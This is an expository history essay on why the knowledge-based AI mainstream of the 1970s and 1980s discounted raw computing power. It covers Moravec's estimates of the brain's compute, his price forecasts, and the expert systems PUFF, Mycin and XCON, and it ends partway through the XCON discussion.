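# Why the knowledge-based AI mainstream of the 1970s and 1980s discounted raw computing power

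## AI research and its computers, 1956 to 1988

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science concerned with making machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as proving a theorem, following a conversation or diagnosing a disease. Researchers have long disagreed about whether programs or computers were holding the field back. In the 1970s and 1980s most of its leaders thought the programs were. They believed progress depended on knowledge, new ideas and good ways of expressing both inside a machine. They gave far less weight to raw computing power, meaning a machine's speed and memory apart from the program it runs. A few dissenters, above all the roboticist Hans Moravec, thought the machines of the day were about a million times too slow.

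The majority view, that computing power was not the main obstacle to AI, is as old as the field's name. In August 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, and three colleagues asked for money to hold a summer workshop on what they called artificial intelligence. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) listed seven aspects of the problem, beginning with computers. It allowed that the speed and memory of existing machines "may be insufficient" to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but said that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but the inability to write programs that took full advantage of existing machines. The four knew the hardware well, and one of them, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, had helped to design the IBM 701, a large computer then in wide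 use. Later in the list, the proposal dismissed as inefficient the method of solving a problem by trying every possible answer in order.

### The laboratories

The workshop took place in 1956, and four of its participants dominated American AI for the next three decades. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built up the group at what became Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started another at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1958. By 1962 McCarthy had moved to Stanford, where his project became the Stanford AI Laboratory. The historian Thomas Haigh notes in *Conjoined Twins* (Communications of the ACM) that all four won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in its first decade, and that no other area of the subject had as many winners in that period.

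Most of their money came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), a research arm of the US Defense Department. *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980* (Skinner, 2012) dates the founding of its computing office to 1962. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Haigh, Communications of the ACM) says ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, with most of the money going to MIT and Stanford and a substantial share going to Carnegie Mellon by the 1970s. The main British centre was Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the target of the critical Lighthill report of 1973.

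These few groups set the tone for a fast-growing field. Membership of the AI section of the Association for Computing Machinery rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the international AI conference of 1977, yet six of its nine invited papers came from Simon, Minsky, McCarthy, two of Simon's former students and a student of one of those students. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, counts seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977, and all eight of their authors held a degree from MIT or Stanford. An opinion that prevailed in these groups could therefore reach most people who learned the subject.

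All four founders favoured symbolic AI, which builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them. The rival approach used neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths change with training. *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (Newell, 1982) describes how the two camps separated. They still went to the same meetings in the early 1960s, but by 1965 the researchers working on networks and other continuous systems were mostly in electrical engineering departments and the symbolic researchers mostly in computer science. In 1971 the international AI conference decided to accept no more papers on pure pattern recognition, the task the network researchers had concentrated on. Newell, who had helped make this history, warned readers that he was a partisan in it.

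### Symbols, search and heuristics

A puzzle of the kind found in intelligence tests shows what working with symbols involves. In picture A a big circle surrounds the upper of two small figures. In picture B the circle surrounds the lower one. Picture C has a big triangle around its upper figure, and the task is to pick, from several candidates, the picture that is to C as B is to A. In 1964 T. G. Evans wrote a program that solved such puzzles. Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, reduced its plan to four steps:

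1. Write a description of A and a description of C.
2. Change the description of A until it fits B.
3. Write a description of that change.
4. Apply the change to the description of C. If the result fits one candidate much better than the others, that is the answer. If not, start again with different descriptions.

The program works on descriptions made of symbols, which stand for things like "circle", "square", "above" and "around". The form of these descriptions is the program's representation of the problem, and it can determine whether the program succeeds. If step 3 produces "the circle moves down", step 4 fails because there is no circle in C. If step 3 produces "the big figure moves down", the answer follows immediately.

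Search means trying alternatives until one works, and the search space is the set of all the alternatives. If there were ten ways to describe each of A, C and the change, the program would have 1,000 combinations to search. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that cuts the search down without guaranteeing the best answer; here it might be "try the shortest descriptions first". A faster computer gets through the 1,000 combinations sooner, but a better representation might leave only ten to examine, and AI researchers prized this sort of improvement. Evans's program did about as well on standard tests as fifteen-year-olds, although it could handle only one type of puzzle and did not get better with practice.

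Newell and Simon had worked in the same spirit from the start. Their Logic Theorist, devised over Christmas 1955, treated a proof as a path through a branching tree of possible operations and used heuristics to prune branches that looked unpromising. Other programmers of the time measured a computation by the number of multiplications it required, but Newell recalled that AI researchers took pride in having none in their programs.

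AI researchers also gave up speed and memory for flexibility, because they found good programs scarcer than machine time. Most programmers were moving to compilers, which translate a whole program in advance so that it runs fast. AI researchers kept to languages that a machine interprets step by step, because these made complicated programs easier to build and alter. They stored data as linked lists, although the links took up half the memory and other programmers objected to the waste.

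### From search to knowledge

According to Newell, it had become clear by 1965 that the main AI programs all relied on heuristic search. Researchers hoped that a few general methods would carry over from one kind of problem to the next. But the techniques that had worked so well on textbook logic gave disappointing results when Newell and Simon extended them in a successor program, the General Problem Solver, and tried them on other problems.

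Researchers responded by giving their programs more knowledge of the subject. MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* already listed "packaged collections of knowledge" among the results its backers could expect. Minsky's students built programs for "microworlds", settings so simple that a program could contain nearly all the knowledge about them. The best known was Terry Winograd's SHRDLU of 1971, which discussed and rearranged a tabletop of simulated blocks in response to typed English. At Stanford, Simon's former student Edward Feigenbaum used the knowledge of specialists instead. His group's Dendral worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory data, and Mycin diagnosed blood infections. Programs that apply many rules taken from human experts to a narrow task became known as expert systems.

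In *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* (1977), the MIT researchers Goldstein and Papert announced that the field had changed its paradigm from a "power-based" strategy to a "knowledge-based" one. They took the contrast from Minsky and Papert, who had used "power" to cover both new kinds of computer, such as parallel ones, and better general methods of search and deduction. Anyone who accepted the contrast in that form could lose faith in general methods, after a decade of discouraging experience with them, and dismiss faster hardware at the same time.

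Newell doubted that the paradigm had truly changed. He observed that heuristic search kept turning up inside the knowledge-based programs, and that where it was absent, the problems were very easy relative to the knowledge built into the programs. Work on search also continued. By 1975 strong chess programs were examining a million positions per move, but they received little attention.

Expert systems then became a business. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, used a program called XCON to configure customers' orders, and claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Start-up companies multiplied. In 1983 DARPA, which funded AI research, began its Strategic Computing Initiative on the assumption that existing AI methods would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. At the end of 1987 the agency abandoned the initiative's main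 project, a self-driving land vehicle. By then the boom in expert systems was collapsing too, largely because most companies could not build up the staff to maintain them.

### The PDP-10

For much of this period, the standard machine in American AI laboratories was the PDP-10, a mainframe that Digital Equipment Corporation first shipped in 1967. It was built for time-sharing, in which many people worked at terminals and the operating system gave each program short turns on the processor. *The Evolution of the DECsystem 10* (Bell, Kotok and colleagues, 1977), a history by members of the company, gives the average speed of each generation in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), the usual measure at the time.

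| Processor | First shipped | Average MIPS | Price of processor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-6 (forerunner) | 1964 | 0.25 | $120,000 |
| KA10 | 1967 | 0.38 | $150,000 |
| KI10 | 1972 | 0.72 | $200,000 |
| KL10 | 1975 | 1.8 | $250,000 |

In the early 1970s, a laboratory's computer executed well under a million instructions per second. In the later 1970s, it executed nearly two million if the laboratory could afford the newest model. Memory was just as limited. A program could address 2^18, or 262,144, words of 36 bits each, about 1.2 megabytes. Later models could hold more memory, but the limit on a single program remained. The Stanford AI Laboratory reached this limit in the early 1970s and changed the operating system so that several programs could share data and in effect act as one larger program.

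Users had to share even this. Digital Equipment Corporation advertised the machine as serving up to 63 people at once. If all 63 had been computing at the same time on a KA10, each would have had about 6,000 instructions per second. Most users were typing or thinking at any given time, so a running program usually got much more than that, but it seldom had the machine to itself.

AI researchers helped shape these computers from the beginning. McCarthy and Minsky advised on the design of the PDP-6, and its engineers designed it to run Lisp, McCarthy's programming language, efficiently. Four people at the Stanford AI Laboratory did much of the groundwork for the KL10. Bell and colleagues reported a proposal at Carnegie Mellon to join 16 to 32 PDP-10-type processors into a machine of more than 50 MIPS. Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that AI researchers needed the biggest and most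 expensive computers they could get. The field that discounted computing power was also one of its heaviest users, so it matters exactly how the field discounted it.

### Four claims about computing power

The most modest claim is that more computing power is not sufficient for intelligence. A bad program running on a machine a thousand times faster produces the same bad answers sooner. This is hard to dispute, but the machines could still have been far too slow, because more power could be necessary without being sufficient.

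A much bolder claim is that existing machines are already sufficient, so the right program would show intelligence on a PDP-10. Anyone who believes this needs some estimate of how much computation thinking takes. Goldstein and Papert came close to this claim when they argued that a very young child already has the basic "hardware" and later gains knowledge. They may have been right about children, but whether a PDP-10 had anything like the hardware of a two-year-old would still be an open question.

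Another claim was that computing power was not what held the field back at the time. Because this claim compares obstacles at a particular date, it could be true in 1955 and false in 1975. The Dartmouth proposal conceded that the machines might be too slow but called programming the greater difficulty. Goldstein and Papert wrote plainly that the field's fundamental difficulties "are not limitations due to hardware" and lay in representing large amounts of knowledge usably. They made a partial exception for vision and speech, where they saw a need for more speed and memory. Researchers could test the claim by giving an existing program more computing power and seeing whether it improved. The test is weakened by people's tendency to choose problems that fit the machines they have. A program for a tabletop of blocks may gain little from a faster computer, but this wouldn't show whether a program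 for a real kitchen would gain more.

Finally, someone may hold that how much computing intelligence requires is not worth studying. This is a view about how researchers should spend their time, so a person could hold it even while believing that the machines were much too slow, on the grounds that the computer industry would speed them up anyway. People rarely argue for such a view in print, so the evidence for it is mostly a lack of discussion. For example, in 1982 Newell, one of the founders of the field, tried to list every intellectual issue that had been prominent in AI or its background. His 36 entries, which he said he compiled from memory, include symbols versus numbers, search versus knowledge, and toy versus real tasks, but none is about how much computing intelligence requires. One entry is "Power versus Generality", but "power" there means a program's ability to do a single difficult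 task. The entry closest to hardware is serial versus parallel processing, which he remembered as much less active in the first decade than the issues around it.

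## The case that the machines were far too slow

Newell's list left out the question of how much computing intelligence requires, which Hans Moravec tried to answer. In the mid-1970s he was John McCarthy's graduate student at the Stanford AI Laboratory, where he was writing programs to steer a robot vehicle by television camera. He came to the question through frustration with the laboratory's PDP-10. He recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) that the machine was hopelessly slow at even basic stereo vision, and so even less able to do the work of a whole nervous system. I. J. Good and Ray Solomonoff were other early advocates of computing power.

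Moravec set out the argument in a memo of May 1976, *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976), which estimated that the human nervous system was about a million times more powerful than existing computers. He also wrote a version for general readers, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976), which he revised in 1978 and published in the magazine Analog in February 1979. There he wrote that the machines were between a hundred thousand and a million times too slow to match people at the things "for which humans are specially wired", such as seeing and hearing. He claimed both that intelligence needs far more power than a PDP-10 had and that the shortage was already holding back research. He estimated the gap in two ways, from the eye and from the number of neurons in the brain. His evidence that the shortage was holding back research came mostly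 from the robot.

### The estimate from vision

Neurobiologists had studied the retina and the optic nerve in some detail, so Moravec started there. Neurons near the retina perform simple operations on the whole image, such as detecting edges or motion. Computer vision programs contain similar operations. One subtracts the average brightness of the surrounding points from the brightness of each point in a picture, which leaves the fine detail.

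The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated each image as a million pixels. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that carries out one simple operation, so he assumed that it applies a thousand such operations to every image. The eye can process about ten images a second. On these figures, the human visual system performs 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 operations a second, each on a million pixels.

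On a PDP-10 with the KA10 processor, a carefully hand-written program needed at least ten seconds to apply one such operation to a picture of 256 × 256 pixels, even with nobody else using the machine. That is a sixteenth of a million pixels. A million-pixel picture would take 160 seconds, if it fitted in memory at all. To do 10,000 of these operations every second, the computer would have to be faster by a factor of

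10,000 × 160 = 1,600,000.

Moravec then cut this to 100,000, reasoning that a program may not need to apply every operation to every part of every picture, and that a general-purpose computer can skip the unnecessary ones. But his figure assumed efficient machine code. Programs in interpreted Lisp would have needed 10 to 100 times as many computers.

The estimate for the computer is solid. Ten seconds for 65,536 pixels is about 150 microseconds per pixel, or some 60 instructions at the KA10's average speed, which is reasonable for averaging a neighbourhood and subtracting. The estimate for the brain is much weaker, because Moravec had to assume that the deeper layers of the cortex compute as intensively as the retina. The tenfold reduction was a guess, and its size was the main point of disagreement, since most AI researchers thought that a clever program could avoid nearly all of the work.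 Even with a thousandfold reduction, though, the job would have needed 1,600 PDP-10s.

### The estimate from neurons

For the second estimate Moravec needed a measure of processing power that would apply to a brain as well as a computer. He borrowed one from information theory. If a system can move to any of *N* equally likely next states, and the move takes *t* seconds, then its compute power is

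log₂ *N* / *t* bits per second.

A system that changes often and unpredictably scores high, and a perfectly predictable one scores zero.

In about a microsecond, a KA10 could execute one of 2⁵ instructions on one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. Those 2²⁷ possibilities amount to 27 bits per microsecond, or 27 million bits per second. Moravec subtracted 18.5 million bits per second because the order of instructions often doesn't matter, so many sequences lead to the same result. He rounded the remaining 8.5 million up to "at most" ten million. The estimate was generous, since the machine's average instruction took more than two microseconds.

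Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to change once a millisecond. If they can all change independently, the brain's compute power is 40 billion bits divided by a thousandth of a second, or 40 trillion bits per second. Dividing that by ten million gives a ratio of four million, which Moravec, working in round orders of magnitude, called about a million.

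Moravec described his assumptions about neurons as "not unassailable", and a neurobiologist could have argued that they made his figure for the brain too low or too high. The figure is too low if a neuron is more complicated than a switch, or if molecules inside it also store and process information. It is too high, by his own definition, if neurons tend to fire together in predictable patterns. He had lowered the computer's figure for this kind of redundancy but not the brain's.

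A more awkward objection is that Moravec measured the brain and the PDP-10 differently. He counted what the brain's neurons could do under any possible wiring, but only what the PDP-10 could do through its fixed set of instructions. A processor with 100,000 switching devices, each able to change in a ten-millionth of a second, rates a trillion bits per second when measured like the brain, which reduces the gap to a factor of 40. Moravec supplied this calculation himself, and in the 1978 version he conceded that the parts of a single PDP-10, rewired for the purpose, might be enough to do the work of the visual system. He replied that somebody would have to design the new wiring and start again for each new task. This is a fair answer for a research laboratory, which changes its programs every week, but it means that much of the factor of a million came from using a programmable machine.

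The two estimates, which he presented as different routes to the same number, agree less closely than he implied, because one covers the visual system and the other the whole nervous system. Before the tenfold reduction, vision alone would need 1.6 million PDP-10s, more than he allowed for the entire brain.

### What slow machines did to research

Moravec did not think intelligence was especially hard to design, because evolution had produced it more than once, in lines of descent that separated when animals had only a simple net of nerves. His memo describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked bowl and, after several attempts, pulls out the cork. He thought the cleverest animals were alike in the size of their nervous systems, which had about a hundred billion neurons, compared with a million for a bee and a thousand for a slug. The comparison is suggestive but hard to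 check. Elephants and killer whales have brains six or seven times the size of a human one, and Moravec could offer only anecdotes and a few experiments as evidence of how intelligent they are.

Hans Moravec compared AI to the history of flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before people managed it. He wrote that an aircraft with too little power for its weight is "heartbreakingly difficult" to get off the ground, but that with enough power even a roof shingle will fly. Engineers can then refine the aerodynamics by experimenting with mediocre aeroplanes, which is much easier than designing the best one from first principles.

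According to Moravec, brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known but were far too slow to run, so researchers spent their time looking for methods that needed less computation, "even where there is no evidence that they exist". AI researchers prized ways of narrowing a search, but Moravec suspected that much of this ingenuity was only a way of coping with slow computers.

His best evidence was the robot vehicle. In the Analog article he explained that his program needed several minutes to process each picture, although he had written it to compute no more than it had to. Testing whether a change improved the program often meant running it on tens of pictures, which took hours. Many promising ideas would have made it 10 or 100 times slower, so one test would have taken days or weeks, and he could not reasonably try them. One idea was to take pictures more often than once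 every two feet, which needed very little extra programming and which he was almost certain would help.

This example is persuasive without any assumptions about neurons. It also shows why it is hard to judge whether computing power mattered. If researchers can't run a method because it needs too much computation, they never see it succeed, and they may conclude that more power would not have helped. Computer chess was one of the few areas where somebody had tried using more power. Moravec noted that in March 1977 a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open against strong amateur players, running on a machine about 20 times as fast as those that had played chess before. He did not report how the same program played on a slower machine, so his account doesn't separate the effect of the speed from that of the programming.

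The largest scientific computers were already about 100 times as fast as a KA10, though they cost around $10 million, compared with half a million for the KA10. Moravec complained that AI research centred on weaker machines than necessary. He thought researchers had stopped discussing the shortage partly because they feared for their funding. He also blamed scientific snobbery, writing that influential people in the field wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, where one first finds the laws and then easily builds the machine. He saw AI as an engineering problem, to be solved by many small improvements and an occasional insight.

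A sceptic could accept all this about vision and still doubt that speed would produce ability in other areas. Chess had a brute-force method, and Moravec knew what he would do with a faster vision program, but it is much harder to say what the brute-force method was for understanding a story. Moravec listed common-sense reasoning with seeing and hearing among the areas where computers had disappointed most, but his worked example of a program short of computing power came from vision. Goldstein and Papert, who blamed the lack of usable knowledge, had also made a partial exception for vision and speech. The history of flight does not settle the matter either. The Wright brothers succeeded in 1903 with a much weaker engine than their rival Samuel Langley's, largely because they had learned how to control an aircraft.

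Moravec answered that more computing power would help researchers find the missing methods, because they could run competing schemes against each other and see which worked. Computers could also do some of the work, for example by turning easily written programs into efficient machine code, and each gain would speed up the next. He had no way to demonstrate this in 1976. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* offers some support, arguing that mid-century algorithms were ahead of what the hardware could run. Frank Rosenblatt, who built early neural networks, was discussing "deep" ones by 1962, and several people found early versions of the method later used to train them. Some key algorithms were still missing, though, so faster machines alone would not have been enough.

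### The price curve and the forecast

Moravec plotted the price of a transistor from 1950 onwards to show that people could expect to close the millionfold gap. The price was $100 in 1951, $10 in 1957 and $1 in 1960. By 1965 a transistor in an integrated circuit cost eight cents, and by 1976 one in a five-dollar pocket calculator cost a twentieth of a cent. The price had fallen 200,000-fold in 25 years, or roughly tenfold every five years.

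He expected computing costs to fall faster over the next five years. When a component became cheap enough for a mass market, as transistors had with the portable radio, its price could fall a hundredfold in five years. The same thing was happening with calculators and digital watches, and he thought microprocessors in cars and washing machines would have an even larger effect. He therefore forecast that the cost of computing would fall a hundredfold by 1981 and then the usual tenfold by 1986, or a thousandfold in total.

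He started with the LSI-11, a small processor that cost under $500 in large quantities. Another $500 would buy enough memory to make what he considered a respectable machine, somewhat less powerful than a KA10. A million dollars would therefore buy a thousand of these machines in 1976 and the equivalent of a million of them in 1986. By his estimate of the brain's power, the million would be enough for human equivalence.

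A million separate computers would be of little use unless they could work together. Moravec devoted much of the memo to a network, based on a design by K. E. Batcher, through which any processor could send a message to any other. The network's cost per processor would grow only as the square of the logarithm of the number of processors. He calculated that even with a million processors, the connections would cost no more than the processors. He sketched versions of Lisp and Algol to run on it, and admitted that these plans were "only partly baked".

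There were good reasons to doubt the date. The hundredfold fall was a guess about a market that hardly existed yet, although dropping it would have delayed the forecast only from 1986 to 1991. The price of the LSI-11 was for bare components bought in bulk. Many experienced engineers also thought chips were close to their limits. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, recalled that in the mid-1970s they warned of trouble from heat, stray atoms and interference between wires. The finest details on a chip were then approaching three micrometres, barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to make them. Manufacturers overcame these problems, so Moravec was right on this point.

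### What a million dollars bought

The economist William Nordhaus later collected the speeds and prices of computers back to the nineteenth century, and his machine-by-machine figures in *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002) can be used to check the forecast. The last column of this table uses his index of computer power to convert each machine's speed into PDP-10s, and scales the result to a budget of a million dollars.

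| Machine | Year | Price | PDP-10s per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-11/34 minicomputer | 1976 | $30,000 | 20 |
| Cray-1 supercomputer | 1976 | $10 million | 20 |
| Cray-2 supercomputer | 1985 | $10 million | 130 |
| VAX 8650 | 1986 | $125,000 | 110 |
| Sun-3 workstation | 1986 | $10,000 | 320 |
| XT-8 personal computer | 1986 | $500 | 1,600 |
| Dell PW420 personal computer | 2000 | $2,500 | 1,100,000 |

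Moravec had forecast that a million dollars would buy the computing power of a million PDP-10s in 1986. It actually bought the power of between 110 and 1,600, so he was wrong by a factor of roughly 600 to 9,000. Part of the error was in his starting point, because he thought a million dollars would already buy the power of a thousand PDP-10s in 1976, but for complete working machines the figure was about 20. The rest was in the rate of improvement. He had expected the amount of computing per dollar to rise a thousandfold, but it rose about fifteenfold from the PDP-11/34 to the Sun-3.

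Moravec was unlucky in his timing. Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) found that the 1970s were the only slow decade since the Second World War, with growth of 22 percent a year, and that progress sped up again from 1985. Over the long run, Moravec's ordinary rate has held up well. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) puts the growth in MIPS per dollar since the 1940s at tenfold about every five years, and elsewhere the group cites Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's estimate of tenfold every 5.6 years. The hundredfold jump never came, and the doubling times in Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998), two years for the 1970s and 18 months for the 1980s, work out at about sixtyfold growth between 1976 and 1986.

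By the standard he set in 1976, the hardware arrived around 2000, about 14 years late. Any index that compares a PDP-10 with a personal computer of 2000 is rough, and a collection of personal computers is not a working parallel machine. But an error of 14 years is modest for a forecast that required a thousandfold improvement, and it does not support the view that a PDP-10 was fast enough.

By then Moravec had changed the standard. His 2004 account traces the revisions, though it doesn't quite match the memo on the first forecast. He remembered proposing an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme for a few billion dollars, but the memo's figure is a million.

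| When he made the estimate | Operations per second to match a brain | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 1 trillion | $1 million system | About 1986 |
| End of the 1970s | About 1 trillion | Supercomputer | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's later figures use a cleaner version of the argument from vision. In his 1998 paper, he estimated that the retina makes a million detections of edges or motion in each image, at ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion operations a second. In the mid-1980s he had scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons.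 He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and that change alone raised his estimate tenfold.

Moravec's estimate of what the brain requires rose a hundredfold in about twenty years, though no great discovery about the brain explained the change. Each revision increased the PDP-10's estimated shortfall, and by the last one the machine was about a hundred million times too slow. A critic could reasonably say that such an unstable number was a poor basis for planning. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second. This would have met Moravec's requirement of the mid-1980s, but by 2004 his estimate was ten times higher.

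## Knowledge as the source of a program's power

Most of Moravec's colleagues thought AI lacked knowledge rather than speed. They believed a program performed well because someone had given it the facts and rules of its subject, and that a faster machine would not supply them if they were missing. More working programs supported this reason for discounting computing power than any other.

### Power and knowledge

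In 1974 Minsky and Papert described two strategies for making machines more intelligent, in a passage that Goldstein and Papert later quoted at length. Researchers who follow the "power strategy" look for new computers or better general methods that would help equally with every subject. Those who follow the "knowledge strategy" look for better ways to express, recognise and use many particular kinds of knowledge.

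Minsky and Papert supposed that a scientist solving a new problem draws on a highly organised stock of facts, models, analogies and ways of planning, all suited to the problem. She uses general methods too, but they doubted that very clever people owe their cleverness directly to better general methods. Apart from her knowledge, including her knowledge of how to organise it, her thinking might differ little from a child's.

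The evidence against the power strategy concerned only programs. Goldstein and Papert wrote that uniform methods of search and logic had proved "hopelessly inefficient" on complex problems involving many facts. Whether a method is too inefficient to use depends on the computer running it, so Moravec could have read the same experience as a sign that the machines were too slow. Goldstein and Papert denied that hardware was the fundamental difficulty, but they did not discuss that reading.

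Feigenbaum (1977) stated the doctrine more sharply in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, writing that a program's ability to solve problems comes primarily from a specialist's knowledge. It depends "only very secondarily" on the generality and power of its inference method, the procedure by which it draws conclusions. He argued that a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist as well, which would be odd if expertise came from general reasoning power. He concluded that programs should be rich in knowledge, even if their methods are poor.

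Feigenbaum was comparing knowledge with methods of inference, not with hardware. His paper ends with a list of problems facing the builders of such programs, and the first is a lack of adequate hardware. But he thought knowledge could take the place of computing. His group had designed a program, SU/X, to identify and track objects from signals, for an application whose details were classified. It used expectations about the situation to interpret the details of the signal. He wrote that engineers who did without such expectations faced an explosion of possibilities and had to look for the largest "number-cruncher" they could get. SU/X performed at an expert level in tests, although only on simulated signals.

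Ten years later he and Douglas Lenat, a researcher at the Texas consortium MCC, turned the doctrine into the "knowledge principle". *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) defined it as the claim that a system performs at a high level "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". They sketched a curve, with no measured points, on which performance rises with knowledge and passes three thresholds. At the well-formedness threshold, a program has just enough knowledge to state the problem. At the competence threshold, it matches a typical practitioner, and up to that point each new piece of knowledge helps more than the one before. At the total expert threshold, it can handle almost all the rare cases too, and further knowledge adds little. They estimated that many useful tasks need only 50 to 1,000 if/then rules for competence, and about as many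 again to get most of the way to total expertise.

Lenat and Feigenbaum classed the trend towards highly parallel and ever faster machines as a kind of "aestheticism", the wish for one elegant key to intelligence. They argued that most difficult tasks cannot be divided among many processors. A million people working on cancer would not find a cure in a fifth of a second, because each experiment takes months and its results determine which experiments to do next. They also argued that when a problem grows exponentially, extra speed removes only a constant factor, whereas knowledge may slow the growth itself.

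The cancer example is weak because the delay comes from laboratory work, which would hold up a knowledgeable program just as much. It is also no argument against a single processor that is a thousand times faster. Lenat and Feigenbaum themselves accepted that a big enough increase in speed could, without their principles, solve problems with a fixed goal, such as beating every human at chess or understanding speech in real time. This was a large concession because seeing as well as a person is also a fixed goal, as is much else that people wanted from AI.

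### One rule from an expert system

It is easier to see why the doctrine appealed to people with an actual program in view. PUFF diagnosed lung disease for the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. A patient breathed in and out through a tube, a computer measured the volumes and rates of flow, and PUFF turned the measurements into a written diagnosis. Everything it contained about lung disease was in 55 rules. Rule 31, put into plainer language, has four conditions:

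1. The patient has at least mild obstruction of the airways.
2. The patient has at least a mild diffusion defect, meaning that gas passes poorly between the lungs and the blood.
3. The lungs hold at least 110 percent of the volume predicted for the patient.
4. The share of this volume that remains after breathing out is at least 10 points higher than predicted.

If all four hold, there is strong evidence (0.9, where 1.0 means certain) that the patient's obstruction is emphysema.

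PUFF works backwards from possible conclusions. To find out whether a patient has emphysema, it looks for rules that conclude "emphysema" and checks their conditions. It can compare the third and fourth conditions of Rule 31 directly with the measurements. It has to work out the degree of obstruction, so it looks for rules that conclude something about obstruction and checks their conditions too. It continues until every conclusion rests on measurements or on the patient's record.

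Feigenbaum printed the results for one heavy smoker whose doctor suspected bronchitis. The obstruction was moderately severe or severe on three measurements. The lungs' capacity to transfer gas was 48 percent of the predicted figure, their volume was 127 percent, and the share of air left after breathing out was 21 points too high. All four conditions held, so PUFF reported emphysema. Another rule linked the patient's productive cough to bronchitis, and the final diagnosis was a mixture of emphysema and bronchitis.

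All this takes very little computing. If every rule had four conditions, PUFF would have 220 conditions to check. Even at 1,000 instructions per check, a KA10 with no other users would finish in about 0.6 seconds. A machine a million times faster would produce the same diagnosis, and a better diagnosis would need better rules or measurements. Researchers who worked on programs like this had good reason to think that hardware was not limiting their progress.

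### How well the expert systems worked

Feigenbaum's colleagues drew PUFF's rules from 100 cases with the help of a specialist, who corrected the program's mistakes. They then tested it on 150 other cases. It agreed with an expert's interpretation in about 90 to 100 percent of them, depending on the disease and on whether the severity had to match exactly or only within one degree. The work took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time and less than 20 person-weeks of the engineers'. The inference engine was Mycin with its rules about infections removed. The same reasoning method could therefore diagnose infections with one set of rules and lung disease with another, which is good evidence that most of the work in a new field was in supplying the knowledge. But the test measured agreement with an expert, not whether the patients had the diseases.

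Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) gave Mycin itself a more demanding test in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, measuring how well it chose drugs for meningitis before anyone had identified the organism responsible. An earlier study of its advice on blood infections was hard to interpret because it was not blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. This time, a physician who did not know Mycin's methods picked ten difficult cases, with at least one each of viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. Mycin, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student all prescribed from the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received served as a tenth prescription. Eight outside specialists then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber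 was a computer program.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Percent | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mycin | 52 | 65 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (average 44.4) | 55.5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 | 60 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 57.5 | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 36 | 45 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 | 30 | 3 |

Mycin got the highest score, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, and ten cases is a small sample. A safer conclusion is that it prescribed about as well as the people who taught the subject. Yu and colleagues attributed its performance mostly to its knowledge, which covered meningitis more thoroughly than most physicians' and was more up to date than any textbook. In one case the recommended combination of drugs had appeared only in the latest specialist journals.

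However, neither Mycin nor PUFF had to perceive anything, and Moravec's strongest evidence came from perception. Doctors had already examined the patient, and Mycin started from a summary of the history, examination and laboratory results, much as PUFF started from measured volumes.

XCON, originally called R1, was the commercial success. Digital Equipment Corporation and a group under John McDermott at Carnegie Mellon began work on it in 1978. It took a customer's order for a VAX computer, worked out which parts were missing or wrong, and drew diagrams showing how the 90 or so components fitted together. Three earlier attempts using ordinary programming had failed, partly because it was hard to see how the pieces of such a program interacted and hard to add new knowledge. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) reported in *Expert Systems* that XCON configured over 97 percent of orders for the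 VAX-11 series, and said they had heard that it repaid its development cost every few months.

XCON's 1980 prototype had about 750 rules and kept making mistakes, and the company almost cancelled the project three times. Expanding the program to about 3,500 rules took more than 50 person-years. Nearly half of the new rules refined what it already did, and the rest covered more types of computer and extra tasks such as laying out cables.

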